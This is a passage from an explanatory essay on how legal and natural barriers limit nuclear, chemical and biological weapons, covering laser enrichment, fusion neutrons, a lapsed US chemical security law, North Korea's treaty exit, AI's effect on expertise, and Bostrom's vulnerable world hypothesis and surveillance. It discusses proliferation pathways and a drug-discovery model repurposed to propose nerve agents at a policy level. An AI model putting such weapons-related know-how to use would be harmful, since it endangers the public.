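Many legal barriers, including rules on DNA orders, could end within a week. Natural barriers do not depend on governments. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the uranium in its ore was still only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and anyone who wanted a bomb from it still had to enrich it or run a reactor. But only guards and locks protected the uranium that the Soviet government had already enriched, and some of the guards went unpaid. In December 1994 police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about a tenth of the IAEA's threshold for a weapon. It probably came from Russia.

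Engineers can lower a natural barrier, however, and no government can undo what they have learned. Modern centrifuges use a fiftieth of the electricity that the old diffusion plants used, and the theoretical minimum for separating isotopes is far lower still. In the next few decades, lasers may make uranium easier to enrich, and fusion power stations may provide a new source of the neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium.

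### Laser enrichment

Laser enrichment, which separates uranium isotopes with finely tuned light instead of spinning centrifuges, has taken decades to develop. Acton recounts that the company running the American laser programme abandoned it in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. In 2003 the same company gave up on SILEX, an Australian laser process, as too expensive. General Electric bought the rights to SILEX in 2006, and its venture, Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), obtained an American licence for a plant in North Carolina in 2012. Low uranium prices then stalled the project, according to *SILEX*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS.

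New owners, the Australian company Silex Systems and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco, have since revived the project. Silex reports that in October 2025 the process reached level 6 of 9 on the US Department of Energy's scale of technical readiness. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reported on 1 December that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had licensed GLE to build and run a plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The review took 16 months, about half as long as earlier reviews of enrichment plants. GLE has started preparing the site but has not yet made a final decision to invest.

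The licence allows up to six million separative work units a year, nearly half of what American power stations use. GLE plans to start with depleted uranium, the waste from older enrichment plants, and could turn it into as much as 2,000 tonnes of natural-grade uranium a year. That is about 3 per cent of what the world's mines produced in 2024.

Reviewers concerned with the spread of weapons worry mostly about secret enrichment plants. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant able to make a weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium each year could be smaller than a basketball court. It would also use less electricity than a centrifuge plant, so satellites and power records would give inspectors fewer clues. Lasers have many uses in medicine and industry, so suspicious purchases are harder to tell from ordinary ones. CSIS adds that the IAEA's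 inspectors developed their methods for centrifuge plants.

Both reviews also describe obstacles. NTI expects a secret laser programme to need highly specialised experts and equipment that many states would struggle to get. CSIS considers the technology well beyond the abilities of terrorist groups and worries more about states that already have advanced industry. Like centrifuge plants, a laser plant of this type would need uranium hexafluoride, so it would depend on earlier processing steps that the IAEA already monitors. Outsiders have so far confirmed little of what GLE claims about energy use.

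A small laser plant should be compared with a small secret centrifuge plant, because a government hiding a weapons programme would not build a commercial plant like those NTI uses for comparison, which can cover tens of thousands of square metres. Kemp found that nearly every state could already build a small secret centrifuge plant and that it would be very hard to detect. Lasers may therefore add less to the danger than the small size of a laser plant suggests, at least until they become cheaper and simpler than a basic centrifuge.

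Acton asked in 2016 whether a profitable American plant would inspire other countries to develop the technology. GLE can classify its designs, but it cannot hide that the process works, and this alone could persuade a foreign government to fund its own research. Refusing a licence might not have helped, because Silex might have tried to take the process to another country.

The American government has not settled this question in public. In 2010 the American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, asked the NRC to make every applicant for an enrichment licence assess the risk of spreading weapons. The NRC refused. *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) gives the reason, which is that companies lack the secret intelligence such an assessment needs. The NRC added that the State Department and other agencies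 do this work, and had assessed SILEX before Australia shared the technology in 1999. The point about intelligence is reasonable, but the 1999 assessment predates GLE's large-scale demonstration by 26 years. CSIS says many current debates still rely on outdated analyses, and wants a new assessment that the public can read.

### Neutrons from fusion

A fusion power station would release energy by joining light nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium. This also releases fast neutrons, which could turn uranium-238 into plutonium. So far only fission reactors have supplied enough neutrons to make plutonium by the kilogram. Fusion would give more countries a strong source of neutrons, though a weapons programme would still need uranium.

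No fusion plant sells electricity yet, but companies are aiming for commercial plants in the 2030s, according to Hammoud and Khan (2026) in *A new look at non-proliferation for fusion energy*. They also cite modelling in which a fusion device containing uranium-238 or similar material makes around 20 kilograms of plutonium or weapons-usable uranium a week. If all of this were plutonium, a week's output would be two and a half times the IAEA's threshold.

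Glaser and Goldston are more reassuring. In *Proliferation risks of magnetic fusion energy* (2012), they considered a secret fusion plant, secret production in a declared plant, and a state that openly starts making fissile material. In each case they found that the risk could be much lower than with fission, provided that designers make room for safeguards.

*Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) explains why an open dash for a weapon would be slower with a fusion plant than with a fission plant. A fission plant already contains uranium, plutonium and spent fuel, whereas a fusion plant has no fissile material when the dash begins. Outsiders could also disable a fusion plant with little risk of contamination. According to the paper, producing a useful quantity would take months to years, depending on the plant. It also cites an estimate by Glaser and Goldston of one to two months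 to produce enough material for a first weapon. Most of that time would be spent altering and restarting the plant, so the estimate is compatible with production of 20 kilograms a week once the changes were complete. Other governments would therefore have to act during the first weeks.

Inspectors outside a fusion reactor may be able to detect secret production of fissile material inside it. When nuclei split, the fragments give off antineutrinos, which pass through almost anything, so an operator cannot block them with shielding. *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors* (Glaser, Goldston and Huber, 2025) calculates that even a fairly small on-site detector should confirm the production of a few kilograms of plutonium within 30 days.

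At present nobody has to install one. A speaker at the University of Illinois (2026), presenting the work of the fusion company Helion, concluded that IAEA safeguards will cover a fusion system only if its design involves nuclear material. The agency could still ask for access in countries with an Additional Protocol. In the United States, the NRC's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026) proposes to license fusion machines under its rules for radioactive by-products. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Fusion Framework* supports this approach but criticises the draft for having little on safeguards. Hammoud and Khan point out that no British regulator is responsible for preventing the misuse of fusion technology. They want the government to set up an expert group now, because safeguards cost much less to include in a design than to add to a finished plant.

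Fusion may also make the nuclear test ban less of a restraint on countries that already have the bomb. An American start-up is building a fusion facility in Albuquerque that will expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast, according to *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by nuclear-news. If such experiments give designers enough confidence in new warheads, a government could modernise its arsenal without breaking the ban.

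### The lapse of an American chemical security law

Laser enrichment and fusion have been in development for more than half a century, so governments have had plenty of warning. But a legal barrier can disappear suddenly, even if nearly everyone supports it.

After the attacks of 2001, Congress worried that terrorists might steal dangerous chemicals or attack the places that store them. In 2006 it authorised a programme later known as the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. Sites with large enough amounts of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to report them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which came to run the programme, classed about 3,200 sites as high-risk. It required these sites to have security plans and inspected them for compliance.

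Congress never made the programme permanent. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the law expired on 28 July. Congress had still not restored it two years later.

CISA could no longer inspect sites, make them report their chemicals or check their workers against the government's list of suspected terrorists. Before the lapse it had carried out about 160 inspections a month, and more than a third of them had found at least one gap in security. At that rate, the first two years of the lapse cost

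160 × 24 = 3,840 inspections,

of which nearly 1,300 would have found a problem. CISA had also been checking about 9,000 names a month.

These figures do not show how much danger the discontinued checks had prevented. Terrorist attacks with stolen industrial chemicals are too rare for a few years of records to show it either. The lapse also ended the reports that would have shown whether security was getting worse.

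The law's expiry only partly tests what happens when enforcement is removed. Companies kept their fences, and they still had to obey environmental and workplace safety laws, satisfy their insurers and protect their own property. CISA also continued to offer free advice. Security at existing sites probably declines slowly, as equipment wears out and managers spend the money elsewhere. New sites are a greater concern, because their owners may never have had a security plan.

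### North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Treaties have a similar weakness, because a state can leave. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, but suspended the notice with one day left. In 1994, under an agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production and kept its spent fuel in storage under IAEA monitoring.

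The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty and needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had already served the rest in 1993. Other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, but their disagreement did not restrain North Korea.

North Korea removed the legal barrier in a day by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then took another 45 months to test its first nuclear device, in October 2006. Starting from nothing would have taken longer. North Korea had already overcome much of the physical barrier while it was a member of the treaty, and it had a reactor, a separation plant and about 8,000 spent fuel rods when it left.

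The treaty also depends on members believing that they are safer inside it. In nuclear-news' *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (2026), reprinted from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, von Hippel and Mousavian discuss Iran, which has stayed in the treaty. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that Iran had run a weapons programme before 2003, and official American assessments held that Iran had stopped the programme that year and not resumed it. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025. In April 2026 President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's "civilization", and von Hippel and Mousavian argue that any country facing such a threat would want nuclear weapons. Other governments may notice that nobody has bombed North Korea since it left the treaty. But they could also conclude from Iran that building enrichment plants invites an attack.

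### The chance of an unbroken century

Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long period. Suppose that a control has a 1 per cent chance of a serious lapse each year. The chance that it lasts a century without one is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

or 37 per cent. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, it is

0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.90

or 90 per cent.

Nobody can tell from experience which of these rates applies to a real control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for 56 years and the ban on biological weapons for 51. A control with a 1 per cent risk of failing each year would have a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years without failing, and one with a 0.1 per cent risk would have a 95 per cent chance. Fifty years without failure is therefore only weak evidence that a control is good enough for the next hundred.

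The number of separate controls matters as well. Ten countries might each guard a stock of highly enriched uranium so well that the yearly chance of a serious lapse is only 0.1 per cent in each. The chance that all ten last a century is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

which is no better than one control with ten times the risk.

All these figures assume that the years are independent, so that the risk in one year does not depend on what happened in earlier years. Real risks tend to persist, because stable governments usually stay stable for a while and troubled ones stay troubled. Imagine that a control is equally likely to have a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent, and keeps the same risk for the whole century. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of an unbroken century becomes

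(0.999¹⁰⁰ + 0.981¹⁰⁰) ÷ 2 = (0.90 + 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.53

so it rises from 37 to 53 per cent. The improvement comes entirely from the lucky half of cases. In the other half, the control has only a 15 per cent chance of lasting.

Dependence is more dangerous when it links several controls. Two independent controls that each have a 1 per cent yearly risk of lapsing would both lapse in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average. If governments repaired each lapse before the year ended, the chance of a century without a double lapse would be 99 per cent. But a war or the collapse of a government could break both controls at once. If every lapse had such a cause, the second control would add nothing and the chance would fall back to 37 per cent. Repairs can also take longer than a year, as they did when Congress left the gap in the American chemical security law open for years.

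Natural barriers weaken when somebody finds a better method, as when enrichment companies moved from diffusion to centrifuges. They have no yearly chance of vanishing, so this arithmetic does not suit them. Such changes are rare but tend to be permanent. Congress could quickly restore its chemical security law, but it could not make enrichment as difficult as it was in 1950.

### What AI changes

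AI can give people expert help that would otherwise require years of training or a skilled colleague. As expertise becomes easier to get, access to materials matters more. Suppose that one in ten people who want to make a certain weapon has the skill, and that one in ten can get the materials. If the two are unrelated, one in 100 can do both. If AI raises the share with the skill to one in two, the share who can do both rises to one in 20. To bring it back to one in 100, governments would have to cut access to the materials from one in ten to one in 50.

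A small group has almost no chance of making fissile material for a nuclear weapon, and good advice does little to change that. For chemical and biological weapons, most of the additional protection would have to come from the law.

How much AI now helps beginners is uncertain. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so its results may not apply to the much stronger models released since.

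AI may also speed up the engineering that lowers natural barriers. World Nuclear News' *UK, USA enhance cooperation on fusion energy* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory agreed to explore linking their AI supercomputers. They would train the same models on experimental results from both countries to develop fusion power sooner. The purpose is peaceful, but faster development would leave regulators less time to write safeguards before the first plants open. Laser enrichment took 54 years from the start of the American programme to the Paducah licence. If AI halved the time such work takes, governments would lose decades of warning.

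AI could help countries with weak institutions too. Poor organisation ruined Libya's centrifuge programme, and AI could do some of the planning and fault-finding that its engineers did badly. It would help less with officials who hide bad news or give jobs to their relatives. Restricting AI chips is unlikely to prevent this help for long, because the computing power needed for a given ability falls every year.

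Legal lists are more directly vulnerable, because drug makers already switch to new chemicals after each listing and AI can speed up the search for alternatives. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had taken software they normally used to avoid toxicity in new medicines and set it to look for toxicity instead. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them, and many might have been impossible to make or less poisonous than the software predicted.

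Regulators could use the same tools to predict which relatives of a dangerous chemical are also dangerous, and then list the whole family before anyone misuses it. Companies that screen DNA orders have already benefited. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that it had used AI to find a weakness in screening software, and had worked with suppliers to repair most of it before publishing.

Those suppliers could update their software faster than governments can change the law, because they don't need a parliament's approval. AI can shorten the scientific work of listing a chemical, but not the consultations and votes, so it will probably help evaders more than legislators unless officials get the power to add chemicals quickly. Nuclear regulators do not have this problem, because physicists have long known which isotopes can sustain an explosive chain reaction and software cannot design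 new ones.

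## How much policing does restraint require when the inputs are common?

Governments that want to prevent nuclear weapons know which materials to guard, because physics rules out a bomb made of "clay or iron", as the Acheson–Lilienthal board explained. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

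### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In Bostrom's version of the story, Szilard also realises how easy the bomb is to make and wants to keep it secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, and each explanation spreads the secret further. If the American government bans nuclear physics and closes university departments, the physicists who lose their jobs will wonder what the danger is, and some will work it out. Scientists in other countries will discover it for themselves.

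Real events support this part of the story. In 1939 Szilard asked colleagues to hold back their results on chain reactions, and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. American physicists later stopped publishing, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from foreign journals, concluded from this that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

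Confiscation would also fail. No modern society can give up metal. A government could ban glassmaking and seize batteries, but broken glass would lie around for years and people would hide batteries. Meanwhile, attackers would destroy many cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the police may execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build any more. Even then the danger would return once people relearned how to make glass and electricity.

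Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can un-invent it. Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at controlling individuals and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

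Most of the usual remedies would not work against nuclear bombs that were easy to make. Restricting materials is useless when they are already everywhere, and the threat of punishment does not stop someone who is willing to die. Bostrom concludes that a general solution needs policing that can intercept almost every attempt. It also needs global governance strong enough to make every country take part, because attackers could operate from any country that refused.

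Bostrom describes an extreme version of this policing, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit.

### What the conclusion depends on

The case for such drastic measures depends on three conditions: the inputs are common, an attack can do vast harm, and at least a few people want to carry one out. No existing weapon clearly meets them all. Nuclear weapons do vast harm, but fissile material is scarce. Many chemical precursors are common, but a poison does not multiply, so most of the harm stays near where it is released. Pathogens come closest, because many are common and a contagious one can spread around the world, but turning one into a weapon still takes rare skill.

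A weapon that is hard to make can still threaten civilisation if it does enough harm. Bostrom imagines a bomb with a yield of a few kilotons that takes five people with some skill a year to build. Most cities would probably survive in such a world. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Motive is the hardest condition to measure. Bostrom thinks it is plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, whether from hatred, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. There are too few known biological plots to test this. But people with such motives exist, even in jobs with strict entry checks. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a French mountainside, killing 149 other people.

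### One person in a million

If one person in a million has the motive, the number of such people in a world of eight billion is

8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000.

Controls that stop 99 per cent of them leave 80.

Whether civilisation could survive 80 attacks depends on how many people each one kills. Bostrom's threshold, 15 per cent of the population, is 1.2 billion deaths. The table shows how effective the controls would have to be to keep the total below that, assuming each of the 8,000 people attempts one attack and the deaths simply add up.

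| Deaths per attack | Attacks that would reach the threshold | How many of the 8,000 the controls must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | Just over 85 per cent |
| 10 million | 120 | Just over 98.5 per cent |
| 100 million | 12 | Just over 99.85 per cent |
| 1 billion | 2 | All but one |
| Everyone alive | 1 | All |

Controls that stop 99 per cent are good enough in the first two rows of the table. Bostrom suggests that if a new technology let an average person kill at least a million people, the table's five levels of harm might be about equally likely. In that case, 99 per cent controls would prevent devastation two times out of five. That is useful for an imperfect measure, but the standard is very low. Eighty attacks that each killed a million people would cause about as many deaths as the Second World War.

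Even if the motive were a hundred times rarer, the last row would still be a serious problem. There would be 80 people with the motive, and the chance that at least one of them got past the controls would be

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ = 0.55

or 55 per cent.

When only a state programme can produce an input, controls on making it have to deal with about 200 governments instead of eight billion people. All 8,000 people might want a nuclear bomb, but none of them could build one unless they stole the fissile material or ran a government. If one government in twenty wanted a bomb, that would be ten governments, and each would need years of work, which gives others time to notice. Governments also have territory and trade to lose, so others can threaten them or bargain with them, as the United States and Britain did with Libya.

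### From inspecting sites to watching people

In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, or a little more than two per site. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives similar figures for 2025, when the agency also had nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. This is a large but manageable job, although Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, reports that the head of the safeguards department, Massimo Aparo, considers its working environment more financially strained than ever.

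The chemical industry has more sites and gets fewer visits. According to the American Chemical Society, governments had declared more than 5,000 industrial sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention by June 2014, and inspectors had visited just over 2,000 of them. Most but not all declared sites are open to inspection, according to the British energy department, DESNZ. An older count by the Federation of American Scientists put the number open to inspection at 5,177. In 2015 the OPCW was carrying out 241 industry inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would need about 21 years to visit 5,000 sites once each, though they go more often to the plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals.

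The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A handful of staff at its support unit in Geneva collect declarations from members, but many members do not send them.

| | What needs watching | How many | Routine international inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Sites under IAEA safeguards | Over 1,300 in 2024 | More than 3,000 checks in 2024 |
| Chemical | Declared industrial sites | More than 5,000 in 2014 | 241 in 2015 |
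| Biological | Laboratories and factories | No agreed list | None |
| Bostrom's easy bombs | People | 8 billion | Constant surveillance |

Inspection can fail even when there are few sites. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material Iran had previously declared at several of its facilities, because Iran would not cooperate. The missing information concerns highly enriched uranium, the scarcest and most closely watched input. But the agency had earlier measured the stock, so governments at least know roughly how much to look for.

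Syria is a worse case, and its inputs were more common. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and an international mission removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of its declared chemicals. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) states that the agency could never verify that the declaration was complete and that the agency documented numerous chemical attacks after Syria joined. The agency got regular access only after the Assad government fell in December 2024, and it is still looking for what remains of the secret programme. Even so, no government demanded a challenge inspection there.

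If a large team of inspectors can miss part of one government's programme, it is hard to imagine a team that could watch every kitchen. Bostrom's Panopticon would instead have each person wear a surveillance tag around the neck. Bostrom calculates that the tags, data storage, software and officers would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output in total. That is about $1.1 trillion a year, more than 5,000 times the roughly $200 million that the IAEA spends on safeguards.

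### The risks of surveillance

Mistakes might be a greater problem than cost. Bostrom expects that after attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Suppose that the system caught 99 per cent of the 8,000 plotters and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000. It would catch

0.99 × 8,000 = 7,920 plotters

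and 800,000 innocent people, or about a hundred for each plotter. Even this very accurate system would do no better than the ratio that Bostrom thinks a terrified public would accept, and 80 plotters would still be free.

The system would also give enormous power to whoever ran it. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, help a majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government could make such mistakes permanent, because if a harmful ideology took it over, no other country would be left to try something better.

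Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build anything like this if they waited until a real black ball appeared. A dangerous discovery could spread online within days, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. Governments also don't always cooperate when the danger is obvious. The United States and the Soviet Union lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament.

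Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to approve any use of the recordings. Bostrom does not decide whether the protection would be worth the risk, and suggests starting with smaller steps, such as background checks in some laboratories.

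In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) is very wary of the Panopticon but asks whether somebody could design surveillance that leaves people at least as free as they are today. Nielsen calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning it would come with very strong guarantees, some of them mathematical. Better designs may be possible, since most existing systems had little outside oversight and served the regime that built them. Nielsen points out that Apple knows far more about its customers than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done them little harm. But a system for stopping mass murderers would be of little use unless its operators could arrest people, which Apple cannot do.

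### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) responded to a draft of Bostrom's paper. Hanson had not seen any data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with bombs, germs or computers, although many people in the technology industry were warning that they could. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a lone person cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, had also looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small groups and found none. Sandberg calculated that assault rifles and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and noted that heavier weapons need large support teams.

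This evidence counts against a steady rise in danger, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden jump. Nobody would have predicted Hiroshima from records of the largest bombs up to 1944. Experts can also fail to foresee such jumps. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the American chief of staff during the war, had taught physics and chemistry and still insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Past attacks also took place when small groups could not get fissile material, so they are a poor guide to a world where an equally destructive input is easy to get.

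Hanson also objects that Bostrom looks harder for new benefits of strong government than for new harms. Bostrom says almost nothing about the harms because he considers them well known already. Hanson thinks the distant future may hold unfamiliar ones too. He also thinks unlikely disasters are a bad basis for policy, just as extreme cases are a bad basis for law, and that governments tend to handle extreme scenarios badly, as in their response to fears about nanotechnology. He would give priority to making government work better, so that people could get more of its benefits with fewer of the harms.

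Bostrom and Hanson disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Bostrom's case for the Panopticon holds only if someone finds an easy way to cause mass destruction. Nielsen calls the more hopeful possibility the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with today's limited policing. He believed something like this for most of his life but now has doubts, and regards the friendly and vulnerable worlds as two ends of a range.

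Nielsen argues that chance tries only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a scientist who understands the subject knows where to look. Nielsen is replying to one argument for a friendly world, which is that if disaster were easy to cause, nature would have caused it by accident long ago. With uranium, for example, nature produced working reactors at Oklo two billion years ago, but there is no sign that it ever produced a bomb.

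### Defence instead of denial

Nielsen used to think that the laws of physics and the current state of technology determined whether there was an easy route to catastrophe, but came to see that the surroundings matter too. A virus that causes a pandemic in one population may do little in one that is already immune. Nielsen's extreme example is an imagined planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium. Its inhabitants might never have seen fire, yet the first person to understand the chemistry could set the whole surface alight.

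People have been able to make fire for hundreds of thousands of years. In 2003 an arsonist set fire to an underground train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died. South Korea's railways then replaced flammable seats and panels with fire-resistant ones so that the next arsonist would do less damage, but the country did not try to make matches scarce.

Bostrom also wants governments and scientists to develop protective technology faster than dangerous technology, a principle called *differential technological development*. He would avoid work on laser enrichment, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making nuclear bombs easier to build. In biology, he favours better monitoring of outbreaks, stronger public health services and better air filters. These would supplement restrictions, including a stricter version of synthesis screening in which a few closely watched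 companies would make all synthetic DNA.

Defences against disease have improved greatly. In 2020 the first COVID-19 vaccines won approval about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and governments have since adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. But even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic. If infections double every five days, they double 20 times before the vaccine arrives and grow about a million-fold. If masks, ventilation and early warning slow the doubling time to 20 days, there are only five doublings and infections grow

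2⁵ = 32 times.

The simpler measures therefore make the vaccine far more valuable.

Early warning can work before anyone falls seriously ill. In 2022 British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered young children an extra dose of vaccine, although nobody there had become paralysed. Masks and air filters trap particles whatever they contain, so a good filter protects even against a virus that nobody has identified yet. A vaccine works only against particular diseases, and a screening list covers only what its authors thought of.

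Defence is much weaker against nuclear weapons. No mask or vaccine protects a city from the blast, and Bostrom suspects that affordable protection may never exist. Luckily, their essential material is also the hardest to make. Defence against chemical weapons falls in between. Gas masks and antidotes help soldiers who expect an attack, but most civilians would have neither with them. The poison at least does not spread from person to person.

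Nielsen is uneasy about relying on technology to solve the problems technology creates, because each solution gives more power to the people who design and build it. But a respirator in a cupboard is far less threatening to its owner than a camera that nobody may take off, and it would still work if every government stopped enforcing its laws. People have to buy the respirator before an emergency, though, and they tend to lose interest between emergencies. The American government handed out tens of millions of masks from its emergency stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and did not replace most of them, and in 2020 American hospitals ran short.
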